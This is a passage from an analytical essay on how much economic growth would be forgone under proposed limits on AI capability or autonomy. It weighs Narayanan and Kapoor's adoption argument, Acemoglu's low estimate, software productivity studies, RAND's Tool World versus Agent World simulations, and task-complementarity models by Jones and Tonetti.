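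Elsewhere, however, Amodei suspected that thousands of discoveries could be made if scientists were smarter and better at connecting what biologists already know. His language has also grown stronger. In January 2026 he imagined 50 million people who were all "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner, although the definition he had just repeated uses only the word "smarter". In June, he tied rapid growth to AI that was far better than humans, though he did not say it had to be far better than the best humans.

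His forecast for biology seems to require very many fast minds about as good as the best scientists. Barnett's argument requires less ability, since most workers are not geniuses. Only Altman and Wang clearly tie the gains to intelligence far above the human level, and they give the least detail. None of these authors names a benefit and shows that a million tireless scientists as good as the best humans could not deliver it.

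Even so, a law meant to stop only superhuman AI might not permit the million scientists. A system that matched the best biologist, chemist and statistician would have broader expertise than any human, and it might work a hundred times as fast. A court could reasonably decide that it exceeded human cognitive performance in most domains, even if it was no better than the leading expert in any of them. Legislators would have to specify whether speed and breadth count.

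## The case that adoption sets the pace, and what AI frozen at today's level would yield

Supporters of a ceiling and the heads of the laboratories disagree about how capable AI must become to deliver its benefits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both sides pay too much attention to capability. They argue that people and organisations need decades to put a powerful technology to use, however capable it is at release. They made this case in an April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", and continue it in a newsletter of the same name.

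"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and expects profound changes to work, so "normal" does not mean minor. But it argues that AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that no leap in intelligence will remove the obstacles.

### Speed limits from invention to use

AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, several steps after a model is trained. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes four stages.

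| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models, the technology behind chatbots | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety requires caution |
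| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A model that passes the bar exam may still be of little use to a law firm, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. Developers have to turn the model into a product that people can rely on. Self-driving cars took decades to get that far, partly because they had to learn from experience on the road. Narayanan thinks other AI has now learned what it can from the internet and, like self-driving cars, must learn by doing. If he is right, slow adoption would also slow invention.

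Adaptation can take even longer. Factories gained much of the benefit of electricity only after their owners reorganised production around it. AI as Normal Technology points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In 2016 the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasts still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists have some ability that AI lacks.

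If this is right, a ceiling on AI capability would sacrifice little for a long time, since a superhuman model would be slowed by the same regulators and habits as existing models. The two also doubt that there is much room to improve on human ability, because they think few tasks reward sheer computation as chess does. For example, they expect a trained team with simple software to forecast an election nearly as well as the data allow.

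However, they consider a ceiling unnecessary and even harmful. Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments, and that restricting access to AI would make any eventual shock more sudden. He would rather promote adoption and strengthen institutions. He and Kapoor also believe that people can control AI without any scientific breakthrough, though the attack on Hugging Face has made that harder to accept.

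*AI as Normal Technology* gives much weaker support to a permanent ceiling. It declines to predict what follows the decades of adoption it describes, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen computers. It also concedes that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, treats the economy as a collection of tasks. He then applies a version of Hulten's theorem, which gives a simple formula:

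gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined labour and capital. If AI cut the cost of 5% of the economy's work by 14%, for example, productivity would rise by 0.7%. In his April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated a gain of no more than 0.71% over ten years. The corresponding rise in GDP is 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* The American economy normally grows by about that much in half a year.

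Acemoglu thought even 0.71% might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks with a clear measure of success, which AI can learn easily. He expected smaller savings in harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and nobody can score the outcome objectively. The critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that many other academic economists predict much larger effects.

Later systems give reason to raise both inputs to his formula. The savings he used came from early tools, and software developers now get considerably more from AI than they did from the first coding assistants. Agents can also attempt longer work than those assistants could, which raises the share of tasks affected. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling both would quadruple the gain, to about 2.8%. That is still less than a year and a half of normal American productivity growth, so stronger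 tools alone would not lead his formula to predict explosive growth.

His more important assumption is that AI works only by making existing tasks cheaper or more productive. The formula leaves out drugs and materials that would not exist without AI, which make up most of what Amodei hopes for. His distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better. AI's biggest recent successes have been in mathematics and coding, where people or programs can check the answer. The economist Noah Smith reports in Noahpinion that AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, while employment in long-distance trucking is slightly higher than it was a decade ago.

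Acemoglu applied the measured effects of early tools to the following ten years, so his figure is also a rough estimate of what AI would yield if it had stopped improving in about 2023. AI frozen in late 2026 would be much more capable.

### Slow adoption or weak systems

Results can lag behind AI's apparent abilities because organisations are slow to adopt systems that already work. In that case, they could still collect most of the value later, even if AI were frozen at today's level. But results can also lag because the systems are weaker than they look, and then much of the value has to wait for better ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes this possibility seriously, arguing that the tasks easiest to score in a benchmark are the least like complex professional work.

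The consultancy McKinsey's latest survey mostly points to slow adoption. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue say they are scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Large and small firms can buy the same models, so model quality cannot easily explain the gap, which probably reflects differences in money, technical staff and well-organised data.

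Weak systems may explain more of the variation between kinds of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents say their employers are scaling agents in IT, but only 3% say so for manufacturing, where much of the work is physical. The survey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Its results are self-reported, and a firm that has scaled an agent has not necessarily made money from it.

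Software is a better test, because developers have adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

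Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with accumulated use.

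The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other statistical methods, which compare users only with coworkers who had not yet started, put the average gain at roughly 14% and 18%. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also regard their own estimates as an upper bound for the industry, since few companies are as favourable to AI.

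The gain may have grown with experience because people needed months to learn the tools, which would point to slow adoption, or because Anthropic released two much stronger models during the same months. When He and colleagues tested for an effect from new models, they found an equally large one for an invented release date, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been chance. This suggests the tools worked poorly on old code, although the newer repositories also use more modern technology.

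Review became the bottleneck, as the company's pull requests more than tripled but the number of reviewers grew only by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure would miss defects that emerge slowly.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the extra code reaches users. It matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The figures below show the combined effect of all three.

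| Measure | Change after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +180% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |

Everyone in the treated group had already adopted AI, so a shortage of users cannot explain why the gain shrinks. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release, which economists call weak links. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below one means that abundant AI output cannot make up for a shortage of human effort. But people may have to review the code because AI still makes too many mistakes, and to that extent the limitation is in the AI itself.

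Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, by varying amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The added apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data can't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where some of the gains may be.

The share of code AI writes is a poor guide to its economic effect. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,097 developers, AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly code output by only 3.6%.

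### If no stronger model were trained

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September, Charlie Guthmann (2026) imagines a freeze in which Anthropic and OpenAI publish the trained parameters of their leading models, Fable and Astra, and train nothing stronger. A team could still adjust the models each year with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power used to train them. Companies could improve the software around the models, run their data centres more efficiently and reorganise their work. He asks how much lower growth in GDP and in AI's capabilities would be after one year, five years and longer.

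Guthmann gives no estimate, but his list shows how much could still improve. The list is generous in assuming that companies would have to publish their models, which an actual ceiling probably would not require. Without publication, customers would depend on a few suppliers and might pay more.

According to figures cited by Narayanan, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. This implies that AI saves about a quarter of the time people spend working with it. If its use spread to 40% of working hours over ten years and the saving per hour stayed the same, productivity would end up 10% higher. That would add nearly 1 percentage point a year to normal American growth of about 2%. The 40% of working hours is an invented figure, and today's agents may save more than a quarter of the time. But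 in this example, adoption alone produces a gain many times Acemoglu's, while growth remains far below the rates Amodei has suggested.

The extra growth would also fade once adoption was complete, unless the frozen systems kept speeding up research. Noahpinion describes three gains that would not require smarter AI, and two of them could last a long time. Companies could keep adding copies of existing models as they built data centres and robots. AI could also watch skilled workers refine rare earths or polish mirrors for chipmaking machines, then help other firms catch up. The third gain is the hope that AI will find patterns in nature too complex for people to grasp. That might require training new models on scientific data, which could still be allowed if only general ability were capped, but not if all training were frozen.

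Peter McCluskey, an investor, uses his blog, Bayesian Investor, to quantify a hypothetical pause in AI development. He imagines an international agency that restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Capabilities would still advance at a fifth of the normal pace, and spending on training would fall by 90%. After the pause, regulation would hold progress to half its unrestricted rate.

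| | Without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Rises to 30% a year by 2040 | No figure in his summary |
| Interest rates in 2029 | 11% | 7% |
| AI revenue in 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| AI revenue in 2040 | $201 trillion | $26 trillion |
| Immediate change in the S&P 500 share index | – | −27.8% |
| S&P 500 one year later | – | −17.6% |

These figures come from a model built on one person's assumptions, some of which Bayesian Investor calls "fairly arbitrary". The 30% growth rate is what McCluskey thinks markets would predict in 2028, not his own forecast. The model also implies that AI companies would lose $840 trillion in market value, which is impossible on his own figures because he values the entire S&P 500 at $72 trillion before the pause.

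Most of the lost revenue comes from the slower progress he assumes after the pause, not from the pause itself. He also assumes that half of AI's near-term value depends on new training runs, so he assumes an answer to Guthmann's question rather than finding one. Raising that share from a quarter to four fifths increases the fall in the S&P 500 in his model from 22% to 31%.

Share prices are a poor measure of the value forgone because they reflect the profits investors expect. They can collapse while people continue to benefit from the AI they already have. In McCluskey's model, shares of the non-AI companies in the index fall 12% at first but recover almost all of that loss within a year.

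### Whether better models are easier to adopt

Estimates of frozen AI's value could be too high if organisations need better models to adopt AI at all. A firm can hire a capable person without redesigning its business, because the person learns the firm's habits, asks when something is unclear and notices mistakes. An AI system that could do the same would need far less adaptation than today's. A freeze would then slow the spread of AI as well as forgo the abilities of future models. For this reason, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. The reply comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect superintelligence soon.

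The coding evidence partly supports this objection. According to Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete helped only with writing code, while agents also took over some later stages. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. The full set of tools raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%, so most of the gain still did not reach the final product.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better models cannot remove obstacles outside the technology, such as a licensing law or a dispute between agencies. Product design can matter as much as intelligence. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology. Use of these models rose sharply when GPT-5 began to select the right model automatically, a change that a company could have made even if AI capabilities were frozen.

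Their answer is strongest in medicine, law and government, where rules often require a person to decide. It is weaker in software, where the company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its reviewing to AI within months. Such companies still need mainly reliability from AI, including the ability to work on old code and to produce changes that nobody has to check. A model could do both without surpassing the best human programmers. A ban on superhuman AI would therefore allow much of the improvement that adoption needs, while a freeze at the 2026 level would block most of it.

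## RAND's estimate of the growth gap between AI tools and autonomous agents

Campaigners for tool AI have not estimated how much their rules would reduce output, but an economist at RAND has. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never works alone. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can run as many of them as their computers will support. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster, and its economy was more than three times as large by 2045.

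The average gap across simulations would make a ban on autonomous AI extremely expensive, but the gap in a typical simulation is much smaller. Part of the gap also comes from the model's assumptions about what a tool can do.

### How the model works

The two worlds start with the same population, capital and technology. In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

where K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, H is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology, which makes each worker more productive. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, a standard value. Doubling the capital alone then raises output by 27%, and doubling the workforce alone raises it by 57%.

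In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent is equivalent to, which ranges from one to ten. Because the formula adds agents to people, either can fully replace the other. Models in which some tasks are hard to automate predict less growth.

Companies obtain agents by buying computing hardware. Each year society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on it, and its price falls by 15%. The number of agents is

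N = χ × C

where C is the stock of computing hardware and χ is the number of agents that one unit supports. The unit is a petaFLOP-day, the work of a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day. The range for χ runs from one agent per 100,000 units to one per 100.

A "takeoff" begins at some point between 2026 and 2030, after which χ rises as hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of (2025 price ÷ current price)^η, with η between 0.1 and 1. Sytsma calls this self-replication, although the equation only makes the number of agents more sensitive to the price of hardware. By 2045, a dollar buys 26 times as much hardware as in 2025. It buys about 36 times as many agents if η is 0.1, and more than 660 times as many if η is 1.

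Technology improves through research:

annual increase in A = λ × R × A^φ

R is the effective number of researchers. The constant λ makes total factor productivity grow by 0.9% a year at the start, in line with recent experience. With φ at 0.45, ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from a given research effort by almost a third. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) documented this pattern, finding for example that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

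In Tool World, AI assistants multiply the output of human researchers by 1.1 to 1.9. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, and each counts as between one and 20 people (one passage of the study says ten). φ can also shift by up to 0.03 as agents take over research, because they might get in each other's way or organise themselves better than people do. Even a shift of 0.01 can change the growth gap by nearly a percentage point.

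### The typical gap and the average gap

Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI inputs, and Sytsma labels three of them "pure speculation". He therefore ran the model 1,000 times, drawing a different combination of values each time. The last column of the table below compounds the median growth rate over 20 years.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | GDP in 2045 at median growth (2025 = 100) |
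|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | 143 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 149 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 246 |

At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy ends up 1.65 times as large as Tool World's. Sytsma reports a gap of 3.55 because he compares mean GDP, and in a few runs the agents multiply so fast that output is several orders of magnitude higher. For example, if 99 out of 100 runs had a gap of 1.65 and one had a gap of 192, the mean would be 3.55. Even the mean growth rates, 5.8% and 2.0%, compound to a gap of only 2.08.

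For estimating how much growth a ban on agents would probably prevent, 1.65 is the better figure. The extreme runs still deserve some weight because a small chance of an enormous gain can be worth a lot, but the size of the gains in those runs depends on the most speculative inputs.

About one human-level agent per worker could produce the typical gap of 1.65, even if AI did no research. If companies ran one agent for every human worker, and each did the work of one person, the effective workforce would double. Output would rise by 57% at once and would double once investors had built enough capital to match.

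Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs agents were scarce and not very productive. The result is still odd, because an economy that can use agents should also be able to use tools, and an agent can act as a tool, as Gwern pointed out. This may be because Sytsma's formula for research in Agent World omits AI assistants, although he describes AI as assisting researchers in both worlds. Human researchers there seem to lose their tools when agents arrive.

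### Why the tools achieve so little

In RAND's model, tools add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, mainly because they help only with research. A nurse or an accountant with better software produces nothing extra in Tool World until researchers have improved technology in general. The model therefore omits direct gains like those He and colleagues found at a software company, where AI raised developers' output. The gains through research are also limited at first, because productivity starts out growing by only 0.9% a year. Even assistants that made researchers 90% more productive would initially add less than one percentage point to growth.

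Economists can give AI tools a larger role in their models. Ide and Talamàs (2023) describe firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the exceptions to more knowledgeable "solvers". AI without autonomy can still contribute to ordinary production in these firms as a co-pilot.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several estimates of the productivity gains that Tool World leaves out. Acemoglu's is at the low end. Aghion and Bunel, working from the tasks GPT-4 could perform, estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. If tools added half a point to annual growth through ordinary work, the typical gap in 2045 would shrink from 1.65 to 1.50, and if they added a full point, it would shrink to 1.36. The gap would shrink less if people in Agent World used the same tools.

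Sytsma calls it "unsurprising" that Agent World grows faster, because he defined Tool World as limited by the human population. His simulations show how large the gap would be if tools were as weak as he assumes, but they are not evidence that tools are that weak.

### The jump above 90%

Sytsma also sorted the runs by the share of researchers who were agents. Where the share was below 25%, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. Where it was above 90%, growth was much faster. Different parts of the study put the advantage in 2045 at more than 15 percentage points, at 25 or more, and at more than 30. Sytsma concludes that an economy that only partly automates research may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

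He attributes this to ideas getting harder to find as knowledge grows. In the runs above 90%, productivity growth falls below its initial rate around 2040 and recovers after 2042, when there are enough agents to outpace the growing difficulty.

But measuring agents as a share of researchers can make a steady increase look like a threshold. A share of 50% means one agent per human researcher, 90% means nine, and 99.9% means 999. The top group therefore includes economies with nine agents per human researcher and others with thousands. Its average would be far above the others even if every additional agent contributed the same amount.

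Research may not be the main cause of the jump either. Cheap agents can also do ordinary work, so the runs with the most AI researchers probably also have the most AI workers. In the top group, productivity growth reaches 1.4 times its initial rate by 2045. If the initial rate is the 0.9% that the model starts from, growth reaches only 1.3% a year, which cannot explain an advantage of 15 points, let alone 30. Yet in the same study, technology in this group roughly quadruples by 2045, which would take average growth of about 7% a year. The two figures are compatible only if the initial rate refers to something other than that 0.9%. Until somebody resolves this discrepancy, the 90% threshold is a poor basis for policy.

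### More agents or better agents

Sytsma says that Agent World could represent human-level AI or even superintelligence. But his upper limit of ten workers per agent assumes that an agent works around the clock, about four times a person's hours, and is roughly twice as productive. He uses similar reasoning to set the limit of 20 for research. The model treats agents as fast, tireless workers and does not include discoveries that people could never make.

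The production formula also uses only the product of ω and N, so one agent worth ten people has the same effect as ten agents worth one person each. The same is true in research. The model therefore cannot show whether more capable agents would achieve anything that a larger number of less capable agents would not.

This makes the study much more relevant to limits on autonomy than to limits on superhuman ability. A ban on autonomous agents would eliminate the whole growth gap, while a ban on superhuman AI could leave most of Agent World intact unless courts counted speed as superhuman. If regulators limited each AI worker to the output of one person, effective AI labour in production would fall by at most nine tenths, and companies could make up for some or all of that by buying more hardware.

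In the simulations, the growth gap depends most on χ, the number of agents each unit of hardware supports. Investment in hardware and the productivity of AI researchers also have large effects. The ranking depends partly on how widely each parameter is varied, since χ varies a thousandfold and ω only tenfold.

The range for χ may also be too low. Sytsma's benchmark is an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, one petaFLOP-day would support about four agents working human hours for a day. The top of his range is one agent per 100 petaFLOP-days, about 400 times fewer, and he does not explain the difference. If agents matched the brain's estimated efficiency, Agent World could grow much faster than his results suggest.

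### The price of staying with tools

The study also calculates how valuable the safety, stability or fairness of Tool World would have to be to make up for its lower output. The calculation covers the years to 2045 and discounts later output at 8% a year, so output in 2045 is counted at about a fifth of its value.

The answer depends on how much a planner dislikes risk. Sytsma uses a standard formula for the value of output c:

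u(c) = c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

At γ = 1 the formula becomes log(c). A higher γ means more caution. For example, an even chance of getting 1 or 9 averages 5, but a planner with γ = 1 would accept a guaranteed 3 instead, and a planner with γ = 2 would accept a guaranteed 1.8.

For a planner with little aversion to risk (γ = 0.5), Tool World would have to offer extra benefits worth 23% of its output, or 2.8 times GDP in 2025, to match Agent World. For a very cautious planner (γ = 10), 10% would be enough, or 1.2 times GDP in 2025, which is about $32 trillion for the United States. The cautious planner requires less because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few runs with very high growth, which that planner gives little weight. If the growth gap persisted after 2045, the required benefits would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

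Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, so the only risk in this calculation is that they turn out to be less productive than hoped. The estimate measures the value forgone by not building agents and does not address whether to build them. He considers even 1.2 times GDP a fairly low bar, because preventing human extinction could plausibly be worth an infinite amount.

### The value of an earlier takeoff

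Sytsma also estimates the value of bringing the takeoff forward by a year. At a discount rate of 8%, the median is 60% of a year's GDP, and the middle 90% of runs range from 20% to 380%. The median is 70% at a discount rate of 5% and 40% at 12%. He estimates that each month gained would be worth about 5% of a year's GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States.

These figures are probably too high. The method replaces each year's output from about the takeoff onwards with the next year's output, then adds up the discounted differences. That moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that has nothing to do with AI. An economy that grew by 2% a year without a takeoff would gain about 19% of GDP by this method, if the count began in 2027. That is nearly a third of the median estimate and about the same as the low end of the range. A better test would rerun the simulations with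 only the takeoff date changed. The date seems to matter much less than χ or investment in hardware, so the estimated gain might be small.

From these figures, Sytsma infers that safety measures that delay agents by about 24 months or more would cost more than 1.2 times GDP, which is the very cautious planner's price for staying with tools. This can't be true for any single planner if agents are worth having at all, because going without them until 2045 must cost at least as much as getting them two years late. The contradiction arises because he compares a very cautious planner's price with a median cost of delay that doesn't account for caution and includes ordinary growth.

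### How the results compare with forecasts

The simulations leave out unemployment, political resistance and the time that companies need to reorganise. Some runs have thousands of agents for every human and no limit on the electricity to run them. In a later primer, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), Sytsma accepts, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that AI may take time to affect the economy fully.

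Forecasters who allowed for such delays expect a smaller gap. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) how fast the American economy would grow if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, much as in Tool World. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, making it more capable than the weaker agents in the RAND simulations.

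If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in 2045–49, the median superforecaster 4.0% and the median AI expert 5.3%. If progress is slow, the median economist expects 2% by 2050, according to the investment research firm Morningstar. RAND's figure for AI tools is also 2%. The economists' gap of 1.5 points between rapid and slow progress is well below the median gap of 2.6 points in the simulations. Over 20 years, a 1.5-point gap would make the economy about a third larger with rapid progress than with slow progress.

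The economists were uncertain, and their typical range for growth under rapid progress was 1% to 7%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that some doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That history is weak evidence about the effects of machines that can replace workers, because such machines have no precedent either. Other economists gave more specific reasons, including that human labour would remain the bottleneck in some work and that power plants and data centres take years to build. RAND's equations don't explicitly include either obstacle.

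## How unautomated tasks and physical inputs limit growth

RAND's agents can do every job, so human tasks don't limit that economy's growth once agents are plentiful. Many growth economists instead expect people to keep doing some essential tasks for a long time, and expect those tasks to determine how fast the economy grows, however good AI becomes at everything else.

### Baumol's cost disease

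The economist William Baumol described the underlying problem in the 1960s, using live music as his example. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers now produce far more per hour, and their wages have risen. Musicians' wages had to rise too, or few people would have become musicians. Concerts have therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods, and so have nursing, teaching and other services that still take about as much labour as before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

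Baumol's cost disease also slows growth. As manufactured goods get cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to services that have not improved, and the whole economy's growth slows towards the rate of those services. A technology that has improved a lot can therefore matter less for growth, because the goods it makes cheaper become a smaller share of spending.

Computers seem to have followed this pattern. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the price of computing has fallen faster than its use has grown. The figures predate most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which could reverse the decline.

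### Output when tasks are complements

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. They divided production into tasks, with machines doing a share β of them and people doing the rest. In its simplest form, output is

Y = [β × (K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β) × (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers, so K/β is the machinery available for each automated task and L/(1−β) is the labour available for each remaining one. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and economists call the tasks complements when σ is below one.

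With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents in the formula become −1, so total output is one divided by the average of 1/(output of each task). Suppose people do every task, all tasks have equal weight, and each has an output of 1. Total output is then also 1. If AI starts doing a share *s* of the tasks in unlimited amounts, 1/(output) falls to zero for those tasks. If the workers all stay in their old jobs, the average falls to 1−s, and total output rises to 1/(1−s). If the freed workers instead spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−s) times as much labour as before, and total output rises to 1/(1−s)².

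| Share of tasks that AI does without limit | Output if workers stay put | Output if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The first row matches a remark Jones (2026) made in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford in May. He said that software makes up 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would make the country "just 2% richer". This is correct for the tasks that software does today, but a country with unlimited software would also use it for tasks that people now do. That would raise *s*, and the lower rows show how much that could matter.

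The result depends heavily on the elasticity. Output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ) if workers don't move, or 1/(1−σ) if they do. Jones and Tonetti apply the first formula to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited AI on that third would raise output by 14%. The gain is 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, 238% with 0.75, and infinite with one.

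Their preferred elasticity is 0.3, which gives a gain of 18% (19% by exact calculation). They assume that the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If those workers doubled the workforce in physical jobs, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Jones later published a similar calculation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The journal's managing editor summarises it in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In that calculation, cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs, and replacing it raises GDP by 19%, which fits an elasticity of 0.2. GDP would double at an elasticity of 0.5.

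No one has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those values as upper limits, because firms in the studies could also hand whole tasks over to machines. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for AI and human effort in software also points to a low value. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the elasticity may fall as AI spreads. Remote work might replace on-site work easily at first, but most supply chains have stages that need workers on site, and those stages matter more once remote work is abundant.

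*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to weak links. If the elasticity of substitution is as low as these studies suggest, even a superhuman AI confined to cognitive work would fall well short of producing the explosive growth that some AI lab leaders expect.

### How much past growth came from automation

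Jones and Tonetti also used the task model to find the sources of past growth. In their version, a firm can use people or machines for any task and switches to machines when they become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving at the task much faster than people did.

This gives a simple equation for growth in total factor productivity:

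productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with sources of growth other than automation. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For American business from 1950 to 2023, in percentage points a year, the equation is roughly

1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Almost all of the growth therefore came from machines. The low baseline is less surprising given that the data already exclude gains from better education. Jones and Tonetti guess that a college graduate today would not be much better at inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

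They then calculated that halting the automation of new tasks in 1950, while still improving the machines firms already used, would have eliminated 87% of the productivity growth of the next 73 years. Better machines would have kept making the automated tasks cheaper, but the other tasks would have held output back. A freeze on AI's abilities would avoid part of this loss if existing AI could still spread to new tasks, but a law that reserved certain tasks for people would cause the loss even if the permitted AI became much better at everything else.

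The 87% is much less certain than it looks, because there is no official record of which tasks firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, automation in American business rose from 33% of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023, as machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In a January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate is half as high, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The lost growth also depends on the assumed elasticity, falling from 87% to 57% at a value of 0.1.

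### Two scenarios and three endings

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. As in RAND's model, ideas get harder to find. They assume that people become 0.5% better at their tasks each year and that investment stays at 20% of output.

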